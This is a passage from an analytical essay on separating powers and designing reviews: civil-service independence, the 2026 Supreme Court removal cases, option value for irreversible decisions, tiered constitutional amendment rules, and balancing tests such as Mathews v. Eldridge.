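Carl Dahlström and Victor Lapuente think the most important division is between politicians and the officials who work for them. In *Organizing Leviathan* (2017), they argue that its strength depends on whether the two groups rely on different people for their careers. If an official's next promotion depends on the minister's party, reporting the minister's corrupt contract puts that promotion at risk. If it depends on other professionals, the official can object to the contract. The minister also has no reason to cover up for a corrupt official, and each group can gain from exposing the other's corruption.

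They tested this with a survey in which experts described the bureaucracies of more than a hundred countries, including whether merit or political connections decided who got public jobs. Countries with more separate careers had less corruption and more effective governments, even after accounting for differences such as wealth and democracy. Lifetime tenure and special employment laws for civil servants had no comparable link with good government. A secure job doesn't necessarily make an official independent, because someone who can't be dismissed may still want a promotion or a seat in parliament.

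The comparison can't show that separate careers cause good government. The causation may run the other way, since honest politicians may be more willing to hire on merit. An older difference between countries, such as how each built its state in the nineteenth century, could also explain both. And experts who know that a country is corrupt may assume that it hires through connections.

Studies within a single country avoid some of these problems but give mixed results. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared Brazilian towns where the party in power had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. A change of party led to more turnover among school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in local schools that the town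 government did not run. But in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2021), Moreira and Santiago Pérez found that customs offices in the United States did not become more cost-effective when exams were introduced for many customs jobs in 1883.

The evidence is good enough to make separate careers a sensible default for officials who award contracts or inspect buildings. It is a much weaker guide to how separate those careers should be, and it concerns permanent staff more than the political appointees who run agencies.

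### Small losses along several lines

Power can also become more concentrated in a government without any one check being removed. Jon Michaels's *Separation of Powers and Centripetal Forces* describes this process in US national security since the attacks of September 2001. He says power used to be divided between government and private firms, between the federal government and the states, and between political appointees and civil servants.

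All three have weakened. Private contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes outnumbered American troops, and telecommunications companies helped with surveillance. Federal officials direct most of the joint task forces in which federal and local police investigate terrorism. Hundreds of thousands of civil servants at all levels of government have lost their protection against dismissal at will.

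Michaels acknowledges that each change has a reasonable defence. Companies have data and staff that the government lacks. Agencies that don't share information may duplicate or spoil one another's work, and an elected leader can fairly complain if permanent staff ignore instructions. But people who judge each change separately assume that the other two lines stay as strong. Michaels argues that several losses can together breach the constitution even if each is too small to do so alone.

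A simple calculation supports his argument. Suppose an abusive surveillance programme needs help from a telephone company, a state police force and an agency's own staff, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of helping. The programme then goes ahead 12.5 per cent of the time. If one of them becomes more compliant, with a 70 per cent chance of helping, the figure rises to 17.5 per cent. If a second does too, it rises to 24.5 per cent, and if all three do, to 34 per cent. The third change raises the figure by about twice as much as the first, although anyone examining either change alone would see the same increase in compliance.

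This result holds only if the programme needs all three. If the agency needed only one of them, it would already succeed 87.5 per cent of the time, and the changes would matter less. Consolidation also strengthens legitimate programmes, and Michaels accepts that combining several forms of it could multiply the benefits as well as the dangers.

In *The New Separation of Powers* (2009), Eoin Carolan makes the more basic criticism that the three classical powers no longer show where power lies, because administrative agencies now do so much of the governing. An agency may write detailed rules, investigate people who break them and decide whether to fine them. Calling all of this "executive" hides the fact that one agency combines all three layers. Carolan would treat the administration as an institution in its own right and divide power with the aim of preventing arbitrary decisions.

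He is right that the old labels describe government poorly, but they still have some use. The distinction between making a general rule and applying it to one person matters inside an agency for the same reason it matters between branches. Many agencies give those jobs to different staff.

Others think the complexity of modern government restrains its leaders anyway. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official, argues that American presidents after 2001 faced more scrutiny than ever from government lawyers, inspectors general, courts, journalists and campaign groups. A president's order has to pass through many of these people, some of whom leak information.

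Complexity slows a leader's good orders as well as bad ones, and it can make abuse harder for outsiders to see. Leaders can also learn to control a complex system. Justice Neil Gorsuch describes two ways in his separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Since the 1980s a White House office has reviewed the major rules that executive agencies propose, and a 2025 order extended its review to many previously exempt agencies. In 2026 the government also reclassified tens of thousands more jobs so that their holders lost most of their protection against dismissal. A president who can't follow the work of every office may not need to if the people in those offices know they can lose their jobs. Automation could further weaken complexity's restraint on leaders by reducing how many people they need.

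### The power to dismiss

*Slaughter* concerned the independent agencies, which Congress designed to insulate some decisions from the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress created dozens of similar agencies.

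In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not claim they had done anything wrong. According to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*, the Supreme Court let Slaughter's dismissal stand while the case proceeded, without explaining why. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled for the president by six votes to three.

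The power to dismiss officials can greatly reduce how many of them must cooperate with an improper order. Suppose each of five commissioners independently has a 20 per cent chance of going along with such an order, and three must agree. If the president can't dismiss them, the order has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding. If the president can dismiss those who refuse, and the rest can act without waiting for replacements, one willing commissioner is enough, and the chance rises to about 67 per cent. The second figure is probably too low, because it assumes that fear of dismissal changes nobody's mind.

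The same power helps a president carry out a lawful policy that voters chose. If each commissioner has an even chance of supporting that policy, it passes half the time when they are protected from removal and 97 per cent of the time when they aren't. The justices disagreed partly about which of these problems matters more under the constitution.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Supreme Court majority. The constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that no one can do that alone, so the president needs assistants, who are answerable to the president only if the president can remove them. He relied heavily on the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the new departments. On his reading, that Congress recognised that the constitution had already given the president this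 power.

Roberts also argued, following Alexander Hamilton in number 70 of *The Federalist*, that if several people share executive power, each can blame the others and voters can't tell whom to punish. Most of the early American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers of the constitution thought this had left the governors too weak to resist the legislatures. Roberts added that shielding officials from the president doesn't remove them from politics, because it tends to make them more dependent on Congress.

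Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment. In her view, the debate of 1789 settled that presidents could remove officials but left open whether Congress could limit the reasons. Congress had been imposing such limits on commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted them. The majority answered that a long practice can still be unconstitutional.

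Sotomayor agreed that officials should be accountable to the president but wanted to balance this against stability and impartiality. She pointed out that presidents already had a good deal of influence over the FTC because they chose its chair, could press it through the budget process, and could dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. She feared that without protection, the agencies could become tools for punishing a president's enemies and rewarding allies. The limit on members from one party also does little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners.

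Both sides appealed to the separation of powers. The majority wanted to keep the executive branch separate from Congress, while the dissenters wanted to disperse power within the executive branch. Waldron distinguishes these two aims, and here they conflict. The ruling makes the boundary between the branches clearer but concentrates control within the executive.

Hamilton's point about blame is a serious objection to separation in general, because voters can't punish whoever made a decision if they don't know who it was. But a presidential election is an imprecise way to supervise an agency. Voters choose once every four years between candidates who differ on hundreds of subjects, and few will change their vote because a regulator treated one company unfairly. A president in a second term can't run again. The argument works better for broad policy, such as how strictly to police mergers,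 than for a decision about a particular firm.

Gorsuch joined the majority but shared some of the dissenters' worries. He said Congress had given the independent agencies power to make rules and judge cases as well as to enforce the law, probably because it expected them to be independent. The president now controls all these powers, and Gorsuch thought they might be worse in combination than separately. A business that has displeased the president might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but it could then face a new FTC rule against its ordinary practices, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution for a crime that the financial regulator had just defined. Concentration can therefore make a bad decision more severe as well as more likely, because someone who controls many small powers can use them together.

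### The exception for the central bank

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court kept the protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The seven governors have staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president in the bank's 111-year history to try to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications. She denied the allegations and sued.

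Roberts again wrote for the majority, which was five to four and included the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. Early Congresses had chartered two national banks whose directors mostly answered to private shareholders, and the Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Hamilton had argued that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage such a bank's credit. A government that can create money may be tempted to do so before an election, and lenders who expect this will charge higher interest. A government can therefore gain by limiting its own control over money creation.

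The majority rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's reasons. It reasoned that if any alleged misstep were enough for removal, governors would keep that in mind whenever they voted. Cook was entitled to see the evidence and to reply by a set deadline before the president decided. But Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* reported that the majority did not fully define what counts as cause. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Cooked Trump’s Efforts to Remove Fed Board Member Lisa Cook* reported that Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed in a concurrence that the president might still be able to remove Cook once the facts were known.

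The four dissenters had different objections. The ABA Journal reported that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the court had taken up the case too early, while Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett disagreed with the majority on the substance. Thomas said nobody could name an earlier case in which the court had upheld an order blocking a president from removing an executive officer.

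The distinction between the two cases rests on history rather than on how much harm a captured agency could do. Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power stations, among the agencies likely to come under the president's full control. A principle based on the severity of harm would probably protect the nuclear regulator at least as strongly as the FTC. The justices were interpreting a constitution and did not claim to be designing the best possible government, so their rulings show which separations American law allows but are weak evidence about which ones work.

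Congress could respond by taking powers away from the agencies instead of trying to protect the people who run them. If one person must control an agency, it is less dangerous when it can only investigate than when it can also make rules and impose penalties. Gorsuch doubted that Congress could do this. Congress had given the agencies their powers by simple majorities, but a president who wanted to keep those powers would veto any law to take them back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He concluded that the courts would have to restore the limits themselves.

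## Reversibility: the value of delay and of rules that are hard to change

Some decisions, such as giving a US agency new powers, are much easier to make than to undo. A reviewer has to examine these before they are made, but can wait to see how a decision turns out if it is easy to undo.

### What it takes to undo a decision

How reversible a decision is depends on how completely it can be undone, at what cost, by when, and by whom. In 1969 British Rail closed the Waverley Route, a 98-mile railway between Edinburgh and Carlisle. About 30 miles of it reopened in 2015, at a cost of about £300 million. Reopening the line in 1970 would have been far cheaper, because much of the track was still in place and nobody had built houses across the route. Passengers who missed the railway couldn't reopen it themselves, because that required an act of the Scottish Parliament.

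A bad answer to any one of the four questions can make a decision irreversible. For example, a bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment in full and for free, but only in the first hour, so a customer who notices the mistake the next day has lost the money.

The Waverley Route was also easier to reopen in law than in practice. Ministers were legally free to change their minds, but the track was gone. Similarly, by the time the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age for judges, many of the judges had already left. The law can also block a change that would be easy in practice. Turkey could quickly make a new flag, but its constitution forbids any amendment that would change the flag.

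### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why irreversible choices need special treatment. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagine a society deciding how much of a natural area to develop. It can develop some land now and more later, but can't restore developed land. Before the later decision, it learns more about the value of the undeveloped land.

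A planner who compares only the average benefits of development and preservation will develop too much land at first. The comparison leaves out that society can still develop preserved land later if it turns out to have little natural value. This is true even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. The gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

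Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. If it is irreversible, acting now is worth

> 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

A review would reveal which outcome to expect, but the delay would cost 10. After the review, the decision-maker would act only if the outcome was going to be good, so waiting is worth

> 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

Someone who compares acting now only with never acting would go ahead, because 20 is more than nothing, and would give up the extra 30 from waiting.

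Now suppose that people can fully undo a bad outcome but lose R in doing so. Acting now is worth 60 − 0.4R, which is less than 50 only if R is more than 25.

| If the outcome is bad | Value of acting now | Value of waiting for review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo it | 20 | 50 |
| Undoing it costs 60 | 36 | 50 |
| Undoing it costs 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Undoing it costs 5 | 58 | 50 |

Reviewing an action beforehand is worthwhile when the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the burden of undoing it is greater than the burden of waiting. Below that point, it is better to act first and check afterwards, so a shop can let clerks give refunds, then check the receipts at the end of the day.

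The other three questions also affect the result. If people can undo only three-quarters of the harm, acting first is no better than waiting, even when undoing costs nothing. If undoing costs 10 but works only if somebody notices the problem in time, that has to happen at least five times in six for acting first to be as good as waiting. The same calculation applies if only the person who made the decision can undo it, since that person may not want to admit a mistake.

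Irreversibility doesn't always justify a review. If the chance of a bad outcome were 4 per cent instead of 40, acting now would be worth 92 and waiting only 86, even if nobody could undo the action. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve 95 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones, prior review is worthwhile only when undoing a bad outcome would mean a loss of more than about 41.

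In this example, an irreparable harm of 25 is no worse than a larger harm that can be repaired for 25. Irreversibility therefore has no separate effect once the decision-maker counts only the cost of repair and the loss that remains after it. Irreversibility mainly determines whether a review can come afterwards.

Arrow and Fisher also assume that the new information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land, but sometimes people can learn only by acting. Doctors can't discover how a new drug affects patients without giving it to some of them, so if they delayed without running a trial, they would lose time and learn nothing. A small trial is often better than either waiting or treating everyone, because it produces information while most of the decision remains open.

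### Different amendment rules for different provisions

People who write constitutions must decide how hard each part should be to change. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) describes two common models. The US Constitution is short and hard to amend, while most other constitutions are longer, more detailed and easier to amend. If amendment is too easy, a governing party can rewrite the rules to keep itself in power. If it is too hard, politicians can't correct outdated provisions, so they may replace the whole constitution or pressure judges to reinterpret those provisions.

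Dixon and Landau think that making every provision of a constitution moderately difficult to amend could combine the disadvantages of easy and difficult amendment, although some studies have found that constitutions with such rules last longer. A formula for sharing tax revenue between national and local governments may turn out to be unworkable, and legislators should be able to fix it without a long campaign. The rules for choosing judges need to change less often, and a bad change to them is more dangerous. A single intermediate threshold could make the formula too hard to change and the rules for choosing judges too easy to change.

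Dixon and Landau therefore prefer tiers, with easy amendment for most provisions and a harder procedure for a few. They would use the higher tier mostly to protect what they call the "democratic minimum core", which includes free elections, independent courts and, in countries with presidents, term limits. Buchanan and Tullock's theory also supports different majorities for different subjects, but they would choose the majority mainly by how much a decision could harm the people who lose the vote.

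These provisions help people reverse other decisions. If parliament passes a bad tax law, voters can elect a new parliament to repeal it. But if it lets the governing party choose the election officials, voters may lose the means to remove that party. In *Constraining Constitutional Change* (2015), Landau and Dixon argue that antidemocratic changes to a constitution's text are often difficult to reverse. They point out that such changes, or attempts at them, have made incumbents much harder to remove.

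South Africa's 1996 constitution has three tiers. The National Assembly has 400 members, and the nine provinces each have one vote on amendments in the second chamber, the National Council of Provinces.

| Subject of the amendment | National Assembly | National Council of Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Founding values, and the rule that protects them | 75% (300 members) | Six provinces |
| Bill of Rights, and certain provincial interests | Two-thirds (267 members) | Six provinces |
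| Most other provisions | Two-thirds (267 members) | No vote required |

The founding values include human dignity, racial and sexual equality, the rule of law, and regular multi-party elections. Protecting the amendment rule is essential because a two-thirds majority could otherwise lower the 75 per cent threshold and then change the founding values.

The extra 33 votes can matter. After the 2004 election the African National Congress had 279 seats, enough to pass ordinary amendments on its own but 21 short of the number needed to change the founding values. But a constitution's drafters can't know how strong future parties will be. Dixon and Landau warn that a dominant party may be able to reach even a very high threshold without help, so they would not rely on large majorities alone.

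Tiers also do little good if they protect the wrong things. In California, voters can amend the state constitution by collecting signatures and winning a popular vote, but a "revision" must first win two-thirds of the legislature. In 2009 the state's highest court ruled that a ban on same-sex marriage was only an amendment, because it did not change the structure of government enough. Dixon and Landau think this gets the risks almost backwards, because a popular vote is a useful way to reform institutions when politicians want to protect themselves, but is more dangerous when a majority votes on a minority's rights.

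### How Ecuador's president got round the tiers

Ecuador's 2008 constitution has three procedures for change. Two-thirds of the National Assembly can pass an "amendment" without a popular vote. A "partial reform" can change the fundamental structure of the state, but needs both the assembly's approval and a referendum. Only a constituent assembly, a special body convened to rewrite the constitution, can restrict rights or change the amendment procedure. The Constitutional Court decides which procedure applies.

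In 2014 President Rafael Correa wanted to abolish the limit on presidential terms. His opponents argued that this would change the fundamental structure of the state, so voters had to approve it. The court disagreed and allowed the easiest procedure, partly on the grounds that the change expanded people's rights because voters could choose from more candidates. Correa largely controlled state institutions, including the judiciary, and the assembly passed the amendment in 2015. But after mass protests, it delayed the change until after the 2017 election, so Correa had to leave office first.

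His successor, Lenín Moreno, wanted to restore the limit. If abolishing it had expanded people's rights, restoring it might restrict them, in which case only a constituent assembly could do it. The court's reasoning had potentially made the change much harder to undo than to make. Moreno used what Dixon and Landau call a "questionable maneuver" to schedule a referendum before the court could rule. In February 2018, voters restored the limit by a large majority.

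Colombia's constitution had no clear tiers, but its Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third consecutive term in 2010. The court reasoned that a president who stayed in office for twelve years would probably control nearly all the institutions meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling. Colombia's judges had less written authority to intervene than Ecuador's, but they were more independent. A higher tier is only a nominal barrier to someone who controls the people who decide when it applies.

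Dixon and Landau still think Ecuador's tiers helped. Correa's opponents lost in court, but they could tell the public that he was avoiding a vote the constitution required, and the protests forced him to compromise. Dixon and Landau compare tiers to a speed bump because tiers can slow some harmful changes and discourage others, but can't stop all of them.

### Whether amendment rules affect amendments

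Written thresholds for amending a constitution might make little difference if political habits matter more, as Tom Ginsburg and James Melton concluded in 2015 after studying up to 790 constitutions. The number of amendments to a country's previous constitution predicted how often it amended the next one, but the formal rules did not.

Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, objects that they included dictatorships, where governments can ignore the rules, and gave trivial amendments the same weight as major ones. He also doubts that past amendment rates measure a country's culture. He therefore built an index of how hard it is to amend the constitutions of 94 democracies.

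The index mostly adds up the share of votes needed at each stage. A constitution that parliament can amend by a simple majority scores 0.5, and requiring a referendum as well raises the score to 1. Greece scores 1.1, because one parliament must approve a change by three-fifths and the next, after an election, by at least half. The index also includes small adjustments for features such as quorums and a larger one for differences between the two chambers of a legislature. Scores range from 0.5 to 1.51.

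On average, the 94 countries amended their constitutions about once every three and a half years. Stricter rules went with fewer amendments, about one fewer every 16 years for an increase of one standard deviation (0.27) on the index.

Tsebelis also asked experts to rate the importance of each amendment. Countries with strict amendment rules rarely made important changes. Among countries with lenient rules, some made important changes often and others hardly ever did. Lenient rules make change possible, but people may not want it. This may somewhat reassure designers who worry that a reversible rule will keep changing.

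The comparison can't prove that strict rules cause the difference, because countries that value stability may choose strict rules in the first place. Counting amendments doesn't show whether the rules stopped good changes or bad ones. The index leaves out special procedures for particular articles, so it doesn't test whether tiers work. Tsebelis has since defended his emphasis on rules over culture in a book, *Changing the Rules* (2025).

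### When waiting is irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that it is often worth paying to keep options open when a harm could be irreversible, but that precautions can have irreversible costs too. A country that delays cutting its greenhouse gas emissions can't easily remove the gases later, while one that replaces its power stations early can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be smaller than it feared.

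Sunstein adds that in a trivial sense every loss is irreversible, since an afternoon spent playing tennis can't also be spent working. Calling a decision irreversible therefore doesn't settle whether to delay it. A supporter and an opponent of the same project can both argue from irreversibility.

The option-value calculation can include irreversible losses from waiting. In the earlier example, suppose the opportunity might disappear during the review. Waiting is better than an irreversible action if the chance of that is below 50 per cent, but worse if it is above. People may not know the chance precisely, but they can often tell which side of 50 per cent it is on.

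Designers can also give reviewers a deadline and decide in advance what happens if they miss it. If the action could do permanent harm, it should not go ahead without an answer. If delay could do greater permanent harm than acting, the action should go ahead unless the reviewers object by the deadline.

### Small steps that add up

A series of steps that are each easy to undo can also lead to an irreversible result. Suppose a government makes ten changes to the courts, each of which would cost 5 to reverse by itself. Each is below the threshold of 25 in the earlier example, so nobody reviews it in advance. But reversing all ten would cost at least 50, and possibly far more if the changes have let the government replace the judges who might have helped reverse them.

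Something similar happened in Hungary after 2010. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls the result a "Frankenstate", because the government could defend each change by pointing to a similar law in some other democracy. A law that does little harm in one country can do much more harm when combined with laws from several others. Jon Michaels made a related point about American national security, where losses of independence that are tolerable individually can be dangerous together.

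One remedy is to review the total change since a fixed date rather than only the latest step. A court could ask whether a new rule, combined with the government's other changes since the last election, makes it much harder for voters to remove that government. Dixon and Landau favour broad constitutional principles partly for this reason. A list of protected provisions is easier to apply but also easier to evade, because its drafters can't foresee every way to weaken a court.

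A broad principle gives judges more power, which they may misuse. In India, judges select new judges. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down an amendment that would have replaced this system with an appointments commission that gave the executive a much greater role. The court may have been protecting judicial independence, its own influence, or both.

Some constitutions require each amendment to deal with a single subject, so that politicians can't hide an unpopular change in a popular package. This helps voters judge each change, but it also makes it easier for them to overlook the combined effect. An independent body could reduce this risk by publishing an assessment of all the amendments together, while voters still vote on each one separately.

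### Mistakes that entrenchment protects

Making rules hard to change protects bad rules as well as good ones. Amending the US Constitution usually takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022), Richard Albert writes that about 12,000 attempts to amend it have produced 27 amendments, or about one for every 440 attempts. Fifteen of those amendments came in the first third of the constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the third.

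Albert calls the US Constitution "constructively unamendable", meaning that people can amend it in law but not in practice. He blames the combination of deep political divisions and high voting thresholds. The thresholds alone don't explain it, because Americans passed four amendments in less than a decade about a century ago, and some members of Congress found this so easy that they proposed making amendment harder. Choosing how many votes an amendment needs therefore doesn't let the designers of a rule determine how hard those votes will be to get.

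The growth of the country may also have made amendment harder. Dixon and Holden (2011), in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, explain why by comparing votes to coin tosses. If each person votes at random, larger groups tend to split more evenly, so the chance of a two-thirds majority falls from 50 per cent among three people to 19 per cent among 12 and less than 1 per cent among 100. By the same reasoning, the chance of getting three-quarters of the states to agree has fallen from about 1 in 22 with the original 13 states to 1 in 6,500 with 50.

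These figures greatly exaggerate the effect, because real states don't vote at random and those that favour the same party tend to vote together. Dixon and Holden's evidence from American states is suggestive but not strong. In one of their analyses, states with larger legislatures passed fewer amendments, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Still, a threshold that was reasonable for 13 states may be too high for 50. Albert cites Dixon's estimate that approval by 62 per cent of the states, or 31 of them, would now be about as hard to get as approval by 75 per cent was at the start.

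People may be able to amend an entrenched rule repeatedly and still not change it as much as most of them want. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) gives the example of three legislators who prefer tax rates of 2, 10 and 20 per cent when the current rate is 1 per cent. By majority vote, they might raise it to 10 per cent. If they must all agree, they can raise it only to about 2 per cent, because the first legislator will block anything much higher. If each legislator's preferred rate later rises by one point, they can raise the tax again, to 3 per cent, but two of the three will still think it far too low.

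An absolute ban on amendment can cause a more serious problem, because it leaves people with no lawful way to correct a mistake. From 1982 the Honduran constitution banned re-electing presidents and prohibited any amendment to that ban. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya tried to hold a poll on replacing the constitution, and his opponents accused him of trying to stay in power. The dispute ended in a military coup. In 2015 the Supreme Court removed the ban on re-election anyway. Dixon and Landau think the ban on amendment may have contributed to the crisis by leaving the two sides without a procedure they could agree on.

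### Expiry dates and delays

One way to avoid entrenching a mistake forever is to give a rule's protection from amendment an expiry date, or sunset clause. The original US Constitution did this for a clause, won by the slaveholding states, that prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. Nobody could amend the clause until 1808, twenty years later. The clause itself also stopped applying in 1808, and Congress banned the imports from 1 January that year.

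Under the other provision, no state can lose its equal representation in the Senate without its consent. In 1790 the most populous state, Virginia, had about 12 times as many people as the least populous, Delaware. By 2020 California had almost 70 times as many as Wyoming. Both provisions were bargains that helped persuade states to join the union, but later generations can renegotiate the second only if the states that benefit from it agree.

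Albert has proposed that constitutions that now ban some amendments completely should let those bans expire after a fixed period. People could then amend the protected provisions, but only by a more demanding procedure than usual. This would let a new democracy give nervous groups a firm guarantee during its first years without imposing it on later generations. Dixon and Holden suggest letting the required majority fall as the number of voters grows.

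Delay can also replace a veto. Some constitutions require legislators to approve an amendment twice, with an election in between. Unlike requiring a larger majority, this tests how long support lasts rather than how large it is. If a governing party must win the next election to pass its amendment, a party with a 30 per cent chance of winning will fail 70 per cent of the time, while one with an 80 per cent chance will fail only 20 per cent of the time.

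A delay gives people time to discover problems with an amendment, and it does less harm than a permanent veto if the amendment turns out to be good. But the amendment must not take effect until after the second vote. Otherwise a party could use its new powers to win the election that was supposed to test its support.

Delays can't stop a leader who keeps trying. In 2007, Venezuelan voters rejected a package of reforms that would have ended presidential term limits, but two years later they approved a narrower proposal to end them. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 66 per cent. Opponents have to defeat every attempt, because a president who wants to stay in power may need to win only once. A long waiting period after a failed proposal would reduce the president's advantage.

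Countries can also require at least as large a majority to entrench a rule as to repeal it. Without this requirement, a party with 51 per cent of the votes in parliament could pass a rule that takes 67 per cent to repeal, so only its opponents would need the larger majority.

Expiry dates suit laws that grant power better than laws that limit it. An expiry date on a surveillance law makes the government persuade legislators to renew it, but one on a protection for minorities lets opponents end the protection just by waiting. Even with surveillance laws, legislators can end up renewing them out of habit or making them permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 sections of a new surveillance law an expiry date at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

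## When the factors conflict: nuclear launch and emergency powers

A designer who has rated a decision for harm, concentration of control and irreversibility still has to combine the three ratings into one requirement. Different ways of combining them can produce different requirements.

### Four ways to combine the factors

Suppose the designer rates each factor from 1 to 10. They could add the ratings, multiply them or use only the highest. They could also set a floor, which guarantees some decisions a minimum of separation whatever their ratings. The last column of the table shows the sum, with a floor of 25 for jailing someone. The cases and ratings are invented.

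| Decision | Harm | Concentration | Irreversibility | Add | Multiply | Highest | Add, with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down a country's payment network for an hour | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 (1st) | 162 (2nd) | 9 (2nd) | 20 (2nd) |
| Approve a pesticide for general use | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 (2nd) | 216 (1st) | 6 (4th) | 18 (3rd) |
| Delete the only copy of a museum's records | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 (3rd) | 120 (3rd) | 10 (1st) | 17 (4th) |
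| Jail a suspect for a week | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 (4th) | 84 (4th) | 7 (3rd) | 25 (1st) |

Each rule ranks a different decision first. Adding the scores gives the oddest results, because concentration and irreversibility count even when there is almost nothing to lose. Someone alone on an island who burns a shopping list has complete control and can't undo it, so the decision scores 1 for severity, 10 for concentration and 10 for irreversibility. The total of 21 is higher than the score for shutting down the payment network.

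Multiplying avoids this and is better justified, because the product can be an expected loss. If a bad decision would do harm of 1,000, people could repair 80 per cent of the harm, and outsiders would stop half of such decisions, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100. But if each extra point on the designer's scale meant ten times as much harm, adding the points would be correct, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities: log(xyz) = log x + log y + log z.

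Multiplying the ratings can let one low rating cancel two high ones. A company that wants less scrutiny only has to argue down whichever rating is easiest to dispute, as with Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct MCAS. Letting the highest rating decide prevents this. US agencies use this rule for information systems, which they rate separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. But under this rule, a decision rated 9 on all three factors needs no more separation than one rated 9, 1 and 1.

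A floor doesn't need accurate ratings. In 2024 the United States and China both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that would hold however fast or accurate machines became. But the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has taken any steps in line with that statement. Floors also cover only the decisions that somebody thought to list. A sensible compromise is to multiply the ratings in most cases and keep floors for the few decisions where people have a strong motive to underrate the danger.

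### A formula that courts use

American courts have weighed up safeguards in a similar way since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials decided that he was no longer disabled. They stopped the payments without holding a hearing first, though he could ask for one afterwards. The Supreme Court ruled that this was constitutional after considering three factors:

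1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Lawyers often summarise the test as a formula. The government must provide a safeguard if Δp × V > B, where Δp is the reduction in the chance of a mistake, V is the harm a mistake does to the person, and B is the burden on the government. If a hearing would cut mistakes from 10 per cent to 4 per cent and each mistake does harm worth 5,000, the hearing is worth 300 per case. This test resembles Sah and Stiglitz's test for adding a reviewer.

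Reversibility mattered a great deal in the case. The court thought the hearing could usually wait because a claimant who won it would get back pay. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on in the meantime. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Eldridge*, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their house and furniture after the payments stopped. Back pay would not have returned the house. The formula has no term for concentration of control, so a court could apply it without asking whether the agency that saves the money also judges the claim.

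Even the error rate was open to dispute. Claimants who appealed as far as a hearing won 58.6 per cent of the time, which made the first decisions look unreliable. The court preferred to count those victories as a share of all denials of benefits, which gave 3.3 per cent. The low figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed, and the high one covers only people who thought they had a good case.

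The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test within months, in an article subtitled *Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value*. He thought it reduced fairness to a calculation of costs and benefits and left out the dignity of being heard. A related criticism is that its factors have no common scale. Justice Antonin Scalia later compared another balancing test to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Defenders of balancing can reply that a court must rule on the hearing anyway, so refusing to compare the two interests only hides the comparison.

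In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four justices used the *Eldridge* balancing test to decide what kind of hearing the government owed an American citizen whom it was holding as an enemy combatant. Scalia rejected any balancing. In his view, the government had to charge a citizen with a crime or release him, unless Congress suspended the right to challenge detention in court. He was defending a fixed minimum of protection against a test that weighs the government's interest, which the government had every reason to describe as enormous in this case.

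### One person at the top and two everywhere below

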